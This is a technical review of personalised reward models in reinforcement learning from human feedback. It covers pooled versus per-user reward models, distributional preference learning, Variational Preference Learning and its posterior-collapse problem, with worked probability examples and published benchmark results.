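# Personalised reward models: learning individual preferences in reinforcement learning from human feedback

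## Why one reward model fails people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it produces. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success but people can tell a better result from a worse one, such as summarising a text or putting away the dishes. RLHF usually combines many people's judgements into one scoring function that measures success for everybody. Personalised reward models instead give each user a scoring function learned from that user's choices.

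Chatbots already adapt to their users to some degree. Deployed systems typically do this by inserting information about the user into the model's instructions, according to Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) in *PRISM-X*. Training has changed less, and the standard pipeline described in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still fits one reward model to pooled judgements.

### From choices to a reward, and from the reward to behaviour

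Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI described the procedure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early application to language models. They hired labellers, showed them Reddit posts with two candidate summaries each, and asked which summary was better. Each answer yields a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which one the person chose. The first step of training fits a reward model to these pairs. This model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward.

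To connect rewards with choices, most work in the field assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. For a prompt x and responses A and B, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average, over all pairs, of

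loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The second step trains a policy, the model that produces the responses, to earn high reward. Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning for this and subtracted a penalty, β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy π makes a response y more likely than the original model π₀ did, which keeps the policy close to the kind of text in the reward model's training data. Labellers preferred the summaries of a small policy trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

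Neither formula contains a term for the person who made the choice. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) spell out the underlying assumption that the probability fitted in training is the average of everyone's individual probabilities. A reward model trained on all judgements without regard to who gave them is called a pooled reward model. In effect, it describes one fictitious person whose preferences are the population's average.

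### Sixty people and forty

Take a hundred people who ask the same question and see the same two answers, one brief and one detailed. Sixty of them choose the brief answer 90% of the time. The other forty choose it 10% of the time. If everyone contributes equally to the data, the brief answer wins a share of

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest where the model's probability equals that share, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.58/0.42), about 0.32. For the sixty, the true gap is ln 9, about 2.20, in favour of brevity. For the forty it is 2.20 the other way. The fitted figure describes nobody, and more data will not move it, since 0.58 is the right probability for a person drawn at random.

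The policy step then magnifies the error, turning a narrow lead in people's choices into near-certainty in the system's output. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used. The policy with the highest penalised reward then favours the brief answer by odds of e^(0.32/0.05), or more than 600 to 1.

How often would each way of answering give people the response they would have chosen?

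| Way of answering | The sixty | The forty | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Brief at random, 58% of the time | 56% | 44% | 51% |
| Brief for the sixty, detailed for the forty | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Barreto and colleagues present the general case as a game. In each round a player picks one of two responses, chance then supplies a user, and the player scores if that user prefers the pick. Write p for the probability that a given user prefers the first response, and E for the average over users. The best plan is always to pick the response that is more popular on average, for an expected score of max(E[p], 1 − E[p]). Now let the player see the user before picking. The expected score becomes E[max(p, 1 − p)], and for every population

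E[max(p, 1 − p)] ≥ max(E[p], 1 − E[p]).

In the example the two sides are 0.90 and 0.58. They are equal whenever everyone prefers the same response, even if some prefer it more strongly than others. If the forty had chosen the brief answer 60% of the time instead of 10%, the pooled share would be 0.78, and a player who saw each user first would also score 0.78. So, in a choice between two responses, personalisation raises the score only when people disagree about which is better.

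*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common model that gives each annotator a rationality parameter, which is larger for people whose choices follow the shared reward more closely. This is a sensible way to handle careless annotators, but the forty people in the example are just as consistent as the sixty, and only a negative parameter could describe them.

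### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, December 2023) gives a general treatment of the problem. It uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is the annotator's identity. Other examples could be the day of the week or, if developers merge data from groups with different instructions, the instructions the annotator was following.

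Their central theorem identifies the rule by which ordinary training combines such judgements. The Borda count of a response, a notion borrowed from voting theory, is its average chance of winning against the alternatives. Given unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the fitted rewards rank responses exactly in order of their Borda counts. The loss function shows why. At its minimum, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over all opponents, must equal its observed win rate, and the observed average is the Borda count. The predicted average rises with the response's own reward, so a higher Borda count requires a higher reward. (The theorem itself includes a small extra term that guarantees a unique minimum; the ranking is the same.)

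A count of wins measures how many people prefer something but largely leaves out how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback therefore makes the chatbot avoid the subject, which greatly harms the few who need the information.

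Suppose that 80 of 100 students are well off and lose 1 unit of utility each from the information, that the other 20 gain 50 units each, and that every student chooses what is better for them. The average student gains 9.2 units, yet the information loses 80 of the 100 comparisons. If the 20 gained only 2 units each, the average student would lose 0.4 units, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only anonymous comparisons, however many, can always recover the ranking by average utility.

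Some noise in people's choices reveals how strongly they feel, but not reliably enough once the choices are pooled without recording who made them. In the example of the sixty and the forty, the average of the true reward gaps is 0.44, while the fitted gap is 0.32. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) summarises work by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, who assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model and contributes one comparison. They measure the damage as distortion, the worst-case ratio between the welfare from the best single distribution over responses, chosen with full knowledge of everyone's utilities, and the welfare from a distribution learned from comparisons alone. They prove a lower bound on this ratio. Their benchmark is also one distribution for everybody, so distortion does not count what people lose by not getting different responses.

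*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, makes a broader argument based on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The paper concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not transfer directly to reward models. The Borda result is narrower but more useful here, because it concerns the training developers actually do.

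As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a spread of possible rewards in place of a single number. In one version the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability that A beats B becomes

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version outputs probabilities for a row of evenly spaced reward values. A wide spread marks a response on which hidden context probably matters. For a whole data set they compute r², the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between responses. The remainder is spread within single responses.

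They tried this on a data set from the AI company Anthropic in which half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and half which was more harmless. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two together, so the method detected the mixture without any label for it. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Scoring each response by the first percentile of its spread, in the version with evenly spaced values, cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

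The method still cannot learn individual preferences, though, because it has no input that distinguishes one person from another. Fitted to the sixty and the forty, the mean-and-deviation version would find a gap between the two answers about a fifth as large as their combined spread, and it would predict a 58% chance of choosing the brief answer for each of the hundred people. A hundred people who were all close to indifferent would produce the same fit. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) also object in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that the method captures uncertainty about rewards but cannot accurately predict the reward for a particular user.

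### New prompts and new people

A reward model that takes the user as an input may have to serve both seen users, whose preference pairs were in the training data, and unseen users, whose pairs were not. Barreto and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of generalisation. Intra-user generalisation means predicting how seen users will choose when the prompts and responses are new. Inter-user generalisation means predicting the choices of anyone in the population, including unseen users. A method can do well at the first and fail at the second, because a number fitted to one person during training is of no direct use for a stranger.

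An unseen user is not a complete unknown. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, define unseen users as people absent from training who supply a few preference examples afterwards. Fitting the trained model to such a person from those few examples is called few-shot adaptation. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, turn the distinction into a test with four portions of data:

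- training pairs from seen users;
- held-out pairs from the same seen users;
- a small set of pairs from unseen users, for adaptation;
- held-out pairs from those unseen users.

Barreto and colleagues point out that Poddar and colleagues tested their method only on users seen in training. Those tests don't show whether it would work for a new user. Barreto and colleagues also derive a bound on the error, in which more comparisons from the same raters cannot make up for having too few raters.

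### PRISM and Reddit TL;DR

All of this requires data that record who made each judgement, and few public data sets do. Two that come from real people appear throughout the literature.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Each person filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from an AI model. The researchers then asked each person for six conversations: two on any subject, two on something the person valued, and two on something controversial in their community. Participants wrote their own prompts. Up to four language models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider position as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The conversation then continued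 with the highest-rated model, which offered two responses at each turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a pseudonymous identifier. The ratings convert easily into preference pairs, since a higher-rated response to a prompt counts as chosen over a lower-rated one.

The survey's participants largely agreed that factual, fluent and helpful responses matter, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They differed more on the importance of alignment with their values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation was 26. The sample is limited to English speakers and leans White, Western and educated. The researchers also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so a preference for long answers would be hard to detect.

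The Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset contains the comparisons between summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected, with an identifier for each labeller. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset has 179,000 samples. Bose and colleagues dropped labellers with fewer than 50 judgements and kept 40, who had each labelled about 4,000 pairs.

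The value of personalisation is hard to demonstrate on the data Stiennon and colleagues collected. Dong and colleagues found some disagreement among the five most prolific annotators on 49% of comparisons, yet the majority's choice matched each annotator's own between 81% and 87% of the time. Agreement was high partly because Stiennon and colleagues trained labellers to agree with the researchers, showed them cases of disagreement and dismissed the weakest performers. Even so, two labellers agreed only 72% of the time. Part of the remaining disagreement must be noise, but how much is unclear, because Dong and colleagues could not quantify how consistently each annotator judges.

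TL;DR has a few dozen people with thousands of judgements each, while PRISM has well over a thousand people with a handful of conversations each. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so they seldom judged the same pair of responses, which makes their disagreement hard to observe directly. But in the PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues suggest that their pooled model could learn people's tastes indirectly, from preferences that go with certain kinds of prompt, and so serve people better without any information about who they are.

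Even with that help, pooled models fail to predict many of users' choices. Bose and colleagues trained one on features from a strong existing reward model. On PRISM, it predicted 64% of choices for seen users and 61% for unseen users, compared with 50% for guessing. On TL;DR, with 150 training pairs from each seen worker, the figures were 63% and 64%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested leading newer reward models on individual preferences and found that the difficulty remains.

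### What can stand for a user

The coarsest form of personalisation sorts people into types. Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization of Large Language Models*, call this persona-level personalisation and note that it suits users about whom there is little data, while user-level personalisation is finer and needs more. User-level methods differ chiefly in how they represent the user. Poddar and colleagues use an encoder network to infer a hidden vector, the user latent, from a few of the user's preference pairs. Bose and colleagues, like Barreto and colleagues, learn a small set of reward functions shared by all users, called a reward basis, and represent each user by a short vector of weights on those functions. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, attach a learned vector to each user identifier and train it jointly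 with the language model. Cai and colleagues learn a shared starting point, then adapt it into a reward model for each new user with a few training steps on that user's preference pairs. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to write a plain-language profile from the user's earlier choices, then adds the profile to the reward model's prompt.

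## Variational Preference Learning: inferring a user's preferences from a few choices

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in August 2024, infers the user latent from several preference pairs per person. It requires no other information about the person, such as a name, demographic details or a written profile.

### What a single choice tells you

Take the sixty people who usually choose the brief answer and the forty who usually choose the detailed one. A new user arrives, and nothing is known about them except that they come from this population. The probability that they belong to the forty is 0.40. They then see a brief answer and a detailed one, and pick the detailed one. Members of the forty do this 90% of the time and members of the sixty 10% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives

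P(forty | detailed) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86.

Each further choice of a detailed answer multiplies the odds by nine, and each choice of a brief one divides them by nine.

| Choices so far | Probability of belonging to the forty | Probability of choosing brief next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Brief | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Detailed | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Detailed, detailed | 0.98 | 0.11 |
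| Detailed, detailed, detailed | 0.998 | 0.10 |
| Detailed, brief | 0.40 | 0.58 |

A system that asks one such question, then always gives the user the kind of answer they picked, would match their later choices 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Always answering briefly gave 58% and knowing the user's group gave 90%, so in this example most of the benefit of personalisation comes from the first question. Asking three questions and going with the majority choice would raise the match rate to 88%.

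The calculation requires knowing that there are two groups, how large they are, and how often each group picks each answer. A developer with real data doesn't know these things, so VPL has to learn stand-ins for them from the preference pairs.

### A reward with the user as an input

In VPL the reward is a function r(s, z). Here s is whatever the user judges, which could be a prompt together with a response or the position of a robot, and z is the user latent. The Bradley–Terry model carries over with z added:

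P(A over B | z) = σ(r(s_A, z) − r(s_B, z)).

For any fixed z, this is an ordinary reward model. In the example, z could be a single number, +1 for the forty and −1 for the sixty, with the detailed answer's reward exceeding the brief one's by 2.2z. Real tastes differ in more ways, so Poddar and colleagues used vectors of 8 to 32 numbers for simulated robots and 512 or 1,024 numbers for language models, without deciding in advance what the numbers would mean.

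The network has to score s and z jointly. If the reward were f(s) + g(z), g(z) would cancel when the formula subtracts one reward from the other, and the model would make the same predictions for every user.

Training such a model is difficult because the data contain choices but no values of z. To find out how probable a user's choices are, one has to average over every value z might have:

P(choices) = ∫ P(choices | z) p(z) dz.

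The prior, p(z), is the distribution of z before the user has chosen anything. With two groups, the integral is a sum of two terms, and for one detailed choice it is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42. When z is a vector of 512 numbers and r is a neural network, the integral has no formula. A grid with only ten values per coordinate would require 10^512 evaluations. Averaging over random draws from the prior also works badly, because the more choices a user has made, the fewer draws fit them all.

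VPL avoids the integral by training a second network, the encoder. The encoder takes a set of one user's preference pairs and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation for each coordinate of z. These define a normal distribution, q(z | pairs), that estimates what Bayes' rule would give. The encoder learns to make this estimate for users in general, so a new user only requires running it once.

### The lower bound

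Both networks train on a single objective. For any distribution q whatsoever,

log P(choices) ≥ E_q[log P(choices | z)] − KL(q(z | pairs) ‖ p(z)).

The right-hand side is called the evidence lower bound. Its first term is the average log-probability of the user's choices when z is drawn from the encoder's distribution. This term is high if the encoder favours values of z under which the reward model predicts those choices well. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the encoder's distribution differs from the prior and is zero if the two are identical. When the prior is a standard normal distribution, the penalty equals ½ Σ(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), summed over the coordinates of z, where σ now denotes the encoder's standard deviations.

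The example shows how the terms conflict. Suppose a user has picked the detailed answer once, and the encoder only has to output a probability that this user belongs to the forty. The figures below are rounded.

| Encoder's output | Fit | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, which ignores the choice | −1.42 | 0 | −1.42 |
| 0.86, which follows Bayes' rule | −0.42 | 0.45 | −0.87 |
| 1.00, which treats the matter as settled | −0.11 | 0.92 | −1.02 |

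The true log-probability of the choice is ln 0.42, or −0.87. The bound falls below this value by an amount equal to the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the one given by Bayes' rule, so it reaches the true value only when the two distributions match. Training to raise the bound therefore pushes the encoder towards the Bayesian answer and the reward model towards rewards that explain people's choices. Neither network is given the user's group.

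One step of training runs as follows. The program takes a set of pairs from one user and passes them through the encoder, which returns the means and standard deviations. It draws a z from that distribution, computes the rewards of the responses given z, and adds up the Bradley–Terry loss and the penalty. It then adjusts both networks to lower the total. A random draw would normally block this adjustment from reaching the encoder. The standard remedy, which *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) sets out for a related method, is to draw a vector of noise ε from a standard normal distribution and compute

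z = μ + σ ⊙ ε,

where ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The randomness now sits in ε, and z changes smoothly with the encoder's outputs.

In practice, developers multiply the penalty by a weight β. Poddar and colleagues moved β repeatedly between 0 and 1 during training for the simulated robots. For language models, they used 0.0001 on one dataset and zero on the other. Without the penalty, the bottom row of the table has the best score, and training does not reward the encoder for keeping its output spread out. The predictions may still be good, but the spread is then a poor measure of uncertainty about the user. Poddar and colleagues suggest that a model could one day use this uncertainty for safety, by declining to answer when it is too unsure what kind of user it has. That would probably require a β well above zero.

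After training, a new user answers a few comparison questions, the encoder turns the answers into a distribution, and the system draws a z from it. The version of VPL in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* sets the spread to zero at this stage, so the same answers always produce the same rewards. Neither network needs further training. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, timed this step at 0.2 milliseconds per user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for three methods that fit each user by gradient steps. These times exclude the language model's processing of the user's pairs, which all the methods need.

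The policy also takes z as an input, so one policy can serve every user. Training samples z from the prior and rewards the policy according to r(s, z). At deployment, the policy receives the z inferred for the current user. This is another reason for the penalty, which keeps the encoder's outputs in the region of z values the policy was trained on.

### Reading preference pairs with a language model

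Eight preference pairs contain sixteen responses plus the prompts, which is a lot of text for a language model to process each time it scores an answer. The language-model version of VPL compresses the pairs in four steps.

1. A pretrained language model reads each prompt with each response. The program keeps the vector that the model computes at the last token, called an embedding. It does this once, before training, and the embeddings stay fixed from then on.
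2. A small network takes the two embeddings of a preference pair, with the record of which response the user chose, and turns them into one vector for the pair.
3. An attention layer combines the vectors of all the user's pairs, weighting each in light of the others, and yields the mean and spread of z.
4. To score a new response, the program joins z to that response's embedding and passes the result through another small network, which outputs the reward.

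Poddar and colleagues use low-rank adaptation to fine-tune the language model that reads the new response. This trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also tried other ways of getting an embedding, including a weighted average over all the tokens, but using the last token worked best.

With larger datasets, the researchers found that they also had to vary the examples shown with each training pair. They made four or eight copies of every pair and attached to each copy a different random selection of the same user's other pairs. If a training pair always appeared with the same eight others, the encoder could memorise the combination. Varying the selection forces it to learn what a user's choices have in common. Even 16 pairs give 12,870 different sets of eight.

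The attention layer can weigh contradictory choices against each other, as Bayes' rule does when a choice of a detailed response and a choice of a brief one cancel out. Lee and colleagues replaced this layer with a fixed rule in their later variational method. Their encoder outputs a normal distribution for each pair, and the method multiplies these distributions together, so pairs with narrower distributions count for more. The combined distribution for a user narrows with every added pair, which is sensible when the choices agree but also happens when they conflict.

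### Rewards on different scales

Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards learned for different values of z had vastly different scales, which is a problem when training a policy for many users at once but not when predicting choices. In their example, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the same choice probability to two states with rewards of 100 and 50 as to two with rewards of 50 and 0, because the gap is 50 in both cases.

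That example shows a shift in the rewards, not a change of scale. Adding a constant to all of a user's rewards never affects the predicted choices, but stretching the rewards usually does. If someone picks the brief answer 90% of the time, their choices are best fit by a reward gap of 2.2, and a gap of 4.4 would fit them worse. The scale becomes arbitrary when a user's choices are perfectly consistent, as they are for simulated users who follow a fixed rule. A gap of 5 then gives a loss of 0.0067 per comparison, a gap of 10 gives 0.00005, and a larger gap always lowers the loss further. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* treats this as a case of complete separation, in which the fitted probabilities of the observed outcomes reach 1 and no finite estimate exists. The size of the learned gap therefore depends on incidental details such as when training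 stops.

A single policy network trained on such rewards will mostly learn to satisfy the users whose rewards happen to be large. Users are also harder to compare, because a big difference between two people's rewards for the same state may be meaningless.

The solution was to stop using r as the reward and use the predicted probabilities of winning instead:

R(s, z) = average over s′ of σ(r(s, z) − r(s′, z)),

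where s′ runs over 1,000 states sampled from the data. The result always lies between 0 and 1. It is a Borda count for one user instead of a whole population. A state that beats 70% of the others gets about 0.7 from a consistent user, whether the underlying gaps are 5 or 500. The new reward keeps little about how strongly a user feels, but perfectly consistent choices contain no information about that in the first place.

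Poddar and colleagues call this variant VPL-SPO, after Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method that uses similar rewards to handle people whose preferences are cyclic (they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A). On a maze task, VPL-SPO had a higher success rate than unscaled rewards and two simpler corrections. Of those two, dividing all rewards by the largest one worked fairly well, but dividing each user's rewards by their mean worked very badly. On a robot-arm task, dividing by the largest reward did about as well as VPL-SPO.

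### Choosing which questions to ask

Some questions reveal much more about a user than others, because different kinds of user would answer them differently. In the example, a choice between a brief and a detailed answer supplies about 0.51 of the 0.97 bits of information needed to identify the user's group. A pair on which both groups choose the same way 90% of the time supplies none. A pair on which everyone is undecided also supplies none, even though the user's choice is hardest to predict there.

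VPL can search for such questions because its encoder can be run on hypothetical answers. The program samples many candidate sets of two to eight questions. For each set, it runs the encoder on every possible pattern of answers (4 patterns for two questions, 256 for eight). It then picks the set whose answers would, on average, give the most information about z. To keep the calculation simple, Poddar and colleagues assume that all patterns are equally likely, though real users would give some far more often than others.

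In simulated control tasks, policies performed as well with selected questions as with twice as many random ones, according to the paper's main text. The appendix reports a larger saving, with about two selected questions matching about eight random ones. The search for questions runs once, after training, and every new user gets the same questions. Choosing the second question based on the first answer might work better. Poddar and colleagues expect the technique to transfer to language models but tested it only in control tasks.

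### Mazes, robot arms and kitchens

All the control experiments used simulated users. In each, Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with a pooled reward model, distributional preference learning and, in some tasks, an "oracle" given each user's true reward.

In the maze task, a point moves towards one of two goals, and each simulated user prefers whichever state has the shorter path to their own goal. The pooled reward model averaged the two goals, and its policy reached neither. VPL's policy came close to the oracle's success rate. In a harder version with ten possible goals, VPL succeeded more often than distributional preference learning, which settled on a single goal.

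In a second task, a robot arm had to put a box in one of two places on a table. The policies trained without a user latent picked a place at random, while VPL's usually put the box where the user wanted it.

Two more tasks took place in a simulated home. In one, a robot had to leave a bowl at one of five locations, such as the desk or the sofa, and each user had a ranking of all five. Most users ranked the desk first, and the pooled model learned to favour it for everyone. It therefore worked well for the majority and badly for the rest, whereas in the maze it had worked for nobody. VPL recovered the separate rankings, and it still clearly outperformed the pooled model when the number of users rose to 100.

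The other household task was tidying a kitchen. Some users sort objects by material and others by function, and the robot has to infer which rule a user follows from where objects already are. Many observations don't help, because both kinds of user would put the object in the same place. Accuracy rose with the number of questions because a longer list was more likely to include an informative one.

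In the two household tasks, the robot already has routines for moving and placing things. The only decision is where an object should go, and the program picks the location with the highest inferred reward. The tasks therefore test the reward model more than the policy.

### Pets and UltraFeedback-P

Poddar and colleagues built two datasets to test VPL on language, because they knew of no large collection of real preference data with enough disagreement between users.

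The Pets dataset uses 100 sentences that GPT-4 wrote about each of four animals. The prompt is always a request to talk about one kind of pet, and each preference pair consists of sentences about two different animals. There are two types of simulated user. Both like birds best and rabbits least, but they disagree about whether dogs are better than cats, which is only one of the six possible pairings. For each training example, the encoder receives one to four of the user's choices, all between dogs and cats.

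UltraFeedback-P starts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored responses separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each simulated user cares about one of these scores and always prefers the response that does better on it. UF-P-2 has two users, one who cares about helpfulness and one who cares about honesty. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair of responses on which the two agreed or had no preference, which left about 4,000 pairs for each user. UF-P-4 has four users, one for each score. It leaves out pairs on which all four agree and, for each user, pairs that the user scores equally, which leaves about 7,500 pairs per user. The encoder receives eight of the user's other choices in UF-P-2 and between two and eight in UF-P-4.

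The table shows the share of choices that each model predicted correctly. The figures for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, are averages of three runs. Those for Llama 2, a larger model with 7 billion parameters, come from a single run.

| | Pooled | Distributional | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs (GPT-2) | 94.92% | 95.00% | 100% |
| Pets, dogs against cats only (GPT-2) | 63.27% | 70.62% | 100% |
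| UF-P-2 (GPT-2) | 49.84% | 49.57% | 74.75% |
| UF-P-2 (Llama 2) | 47.17% | 49.51% | 76.41% |
| UF-P-4 (GPT-2) | 53.48% | 52.92% | 61.49% |

The Pets result confirms that the method works, but the task is very easy because any one of the choices given to the encoder identifies the user's type. The result also shows how an overall score can hide a failure. A model that guessed whether the user preferred dogs or cats, but predicted every other choice correctly, would score about 92% on the full dataset.

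UF-P-2 is filtered to keep only pairs on which its two users disagree. If both users judge every pair, a pooled model, which cannot tell them apart, will be right about exactly one of the two judgements on each pair and score 50%, however large or well trained it is. VPL's 25-point lead therefore shows that its encoder can tell the two users apart from eight choices, but the lead isn't an estimate of what personalisation would add on ordinary data, where people agree about many pairs.

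Poddar and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on the honesty user's judgements alone, to check that VPL does no harm when there is nothing to personalise. The pooled model reached 77.04% and VPL 77.16%. With all four users in the data, VPL reached only 61.49%. The other three scores may be harder to predict than honesty, but much of the 16-point gap probably arises because the encoder often cannot identify the user, since two or three of the four would have made some of the same choices.

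People also make mistakes when they answer questions about themselves. To imitate this, Poddar and colleagues reversed some of the answers that the trained model received about each user. VPL still beat the other methods when a quarter of the answers were reversed. When half were reversed, it did no better than the pooled model, as one would expect, because the answers were then random. Giving the model more answers improved its predictions, even when many of the answers were wrong.

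Bayes' rule accounts for reversed answers. If a quarter of answers are reversed, a member of the forty appears to choose the detailed answer 70% of the time instead of 90%, and a member of the sixty 30% of the time. One detailed choice then raises the probability of belonging to the forty from 0.40 to only 0.61, but three in a row raise it to 0.89. More answers can make up for unreliable ones if answers are right more often than wrong.

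### From simulated users to people

All of these users are programs with a single fixed criterion. A person may care about honesty in a medical answer and brevity in a recipe, and may choose differently on another day. The language experiments also involve only two or four types of user, and the test users belong to the same types as the training users. A "new" user is therefore just a new set of answers from a familiar type. The experiments don't test whether the encoder could place someone whose combination of tastes was absent from the training data.

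The choices given to the encoder came from a small, fixed set of questions, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. Poddar and colleagues compare this to a survey in which each new user answers a few items, and they would like to use preferences expressed in ordinary conversation instead. With two types of user and 16 fixed questions, the encoder could memorise which answer goes with which type and never learn to recognise a preference for honesty in a pair it hasn't seen.

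*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) objects that VPL needs a fixed number of answers from each new user, which takes effort from the user and prevents VPL from learning from however many answers are available. Every version of VPL does require this effort. The fixed number is probably a requirement in the control experiments, where the encoder is a plain network, but an attention layer can take a set of any size, and the number of answers did vary on UF-P-4.

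In the language experiments, Poddar and colleagues trained personalised reward models but did not use them to train a chatbot, so the evidence that a policy can use the user latent comes only from the robot and maze experiments.

In later tests on less favourable data, VPL did only about as well as a pooled model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built a much larger version of UF-P-2, with 55,636 training examples. The pooled model got 62.25% of choices right, so the two users must have agreed on some of them, and VPL got 62.37%. The pooled model got 57.07% and VPL 57.03% with four users, where VPL failed to improve because of posterior collapse, in which the encoder's output no longer depends on the user.

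Lee and colleagues tested VPL on real people's choices, using a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. On PRISM, VPL predicted 59.2% of choices, averaged over seen and unseen users, while a pooled model predicted 60.1%. On the Reddit summaries, with 100 training pairs per seen user, VPL predicted 58.1% and the pooled model 59.5%. With 150 pairs, the pooled model improved to 60.9%, but VPL changed little, at 57.7%. A reward model that ignored the user latent should have roughly matched the pooled one. VPL fell clearly short of it on the summaries, so either the latent was adding noise or some other part of the design was reducing VPL's accuracy.

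## Swap-guided Preference Learning: when the model ignores the user

Kim and Kim attribute VPL's failure on four user types to posterior collapse, already a familiar problem in variational autoencoders, the models that inspired VPL. Posterior collapse leaves the reward model with no usable information about the user, so it behaves like a pooled model. Their remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), changes both the encoder and the reward model.

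### When ignoring the user costs nothing

VPL maximises a lower bound with two terms, one measuring how well the model predicts a user's choices and the other penalising departure from the prior. If the reward model ignores z, its predictions don't depend on the encoder's output, so the encoder can raise the bound only by shrinking the penalty. The penalty reaches zero when every coordinate of z has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, matching the prior. At that point z is pure noise, and a reward model that started using it would predict worse, so neither network can improve unless the other changes first.

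The sixty people who like brief answers and the forty who like detailed ones show how little a model can lose by ignoring the user. For a user who had picked the detailed answer once, the best possible lower bound was −0.87. A pooled reward model gives that choice a probability of 0.42, so its bound is ln 0.42 with no penalty, which is also −0.87. If each user supplies only one choice, a model that tells users apart therefore scores no better in training. With two choices it can score better, because people who pick the detailed answer once usually pick it again. Averaged over the hundred people, the best bound for two choices is −1.15 with a working latent and −1.36 with a collapsed one.

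Collapse does no harm if everyone has the same preferences. But on UltraFeedback-P with four types of simulated user, SPL was about five percentage points more accurate than VPL at predicting choices from the same data, so the data contained information about the users that VPL failed to learn.

### Why training gives up on the latent

Kim and Kim suggest two reasons why the model ignores the user. People's feedback is noisy and long texts are hard to compress into one vector, so the encoder's output is unstable and the reward model learns to ignore it. The reward model also receives the full prompt and response, which may be enough to fit much of the data without z.

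An experiment supports the diagnosis by measuring how much the probability the model gives to a user's real choice changes when random noise from the prior replaces the inferred z. In VPL, the difference stayed negligible throughout training. The encoder's means and log-variances carried some signal at first, but they soon drifted to zero, their values in the prior. In SPL, the model continued to give the real choice a higher probability with the inferred z than with noise.

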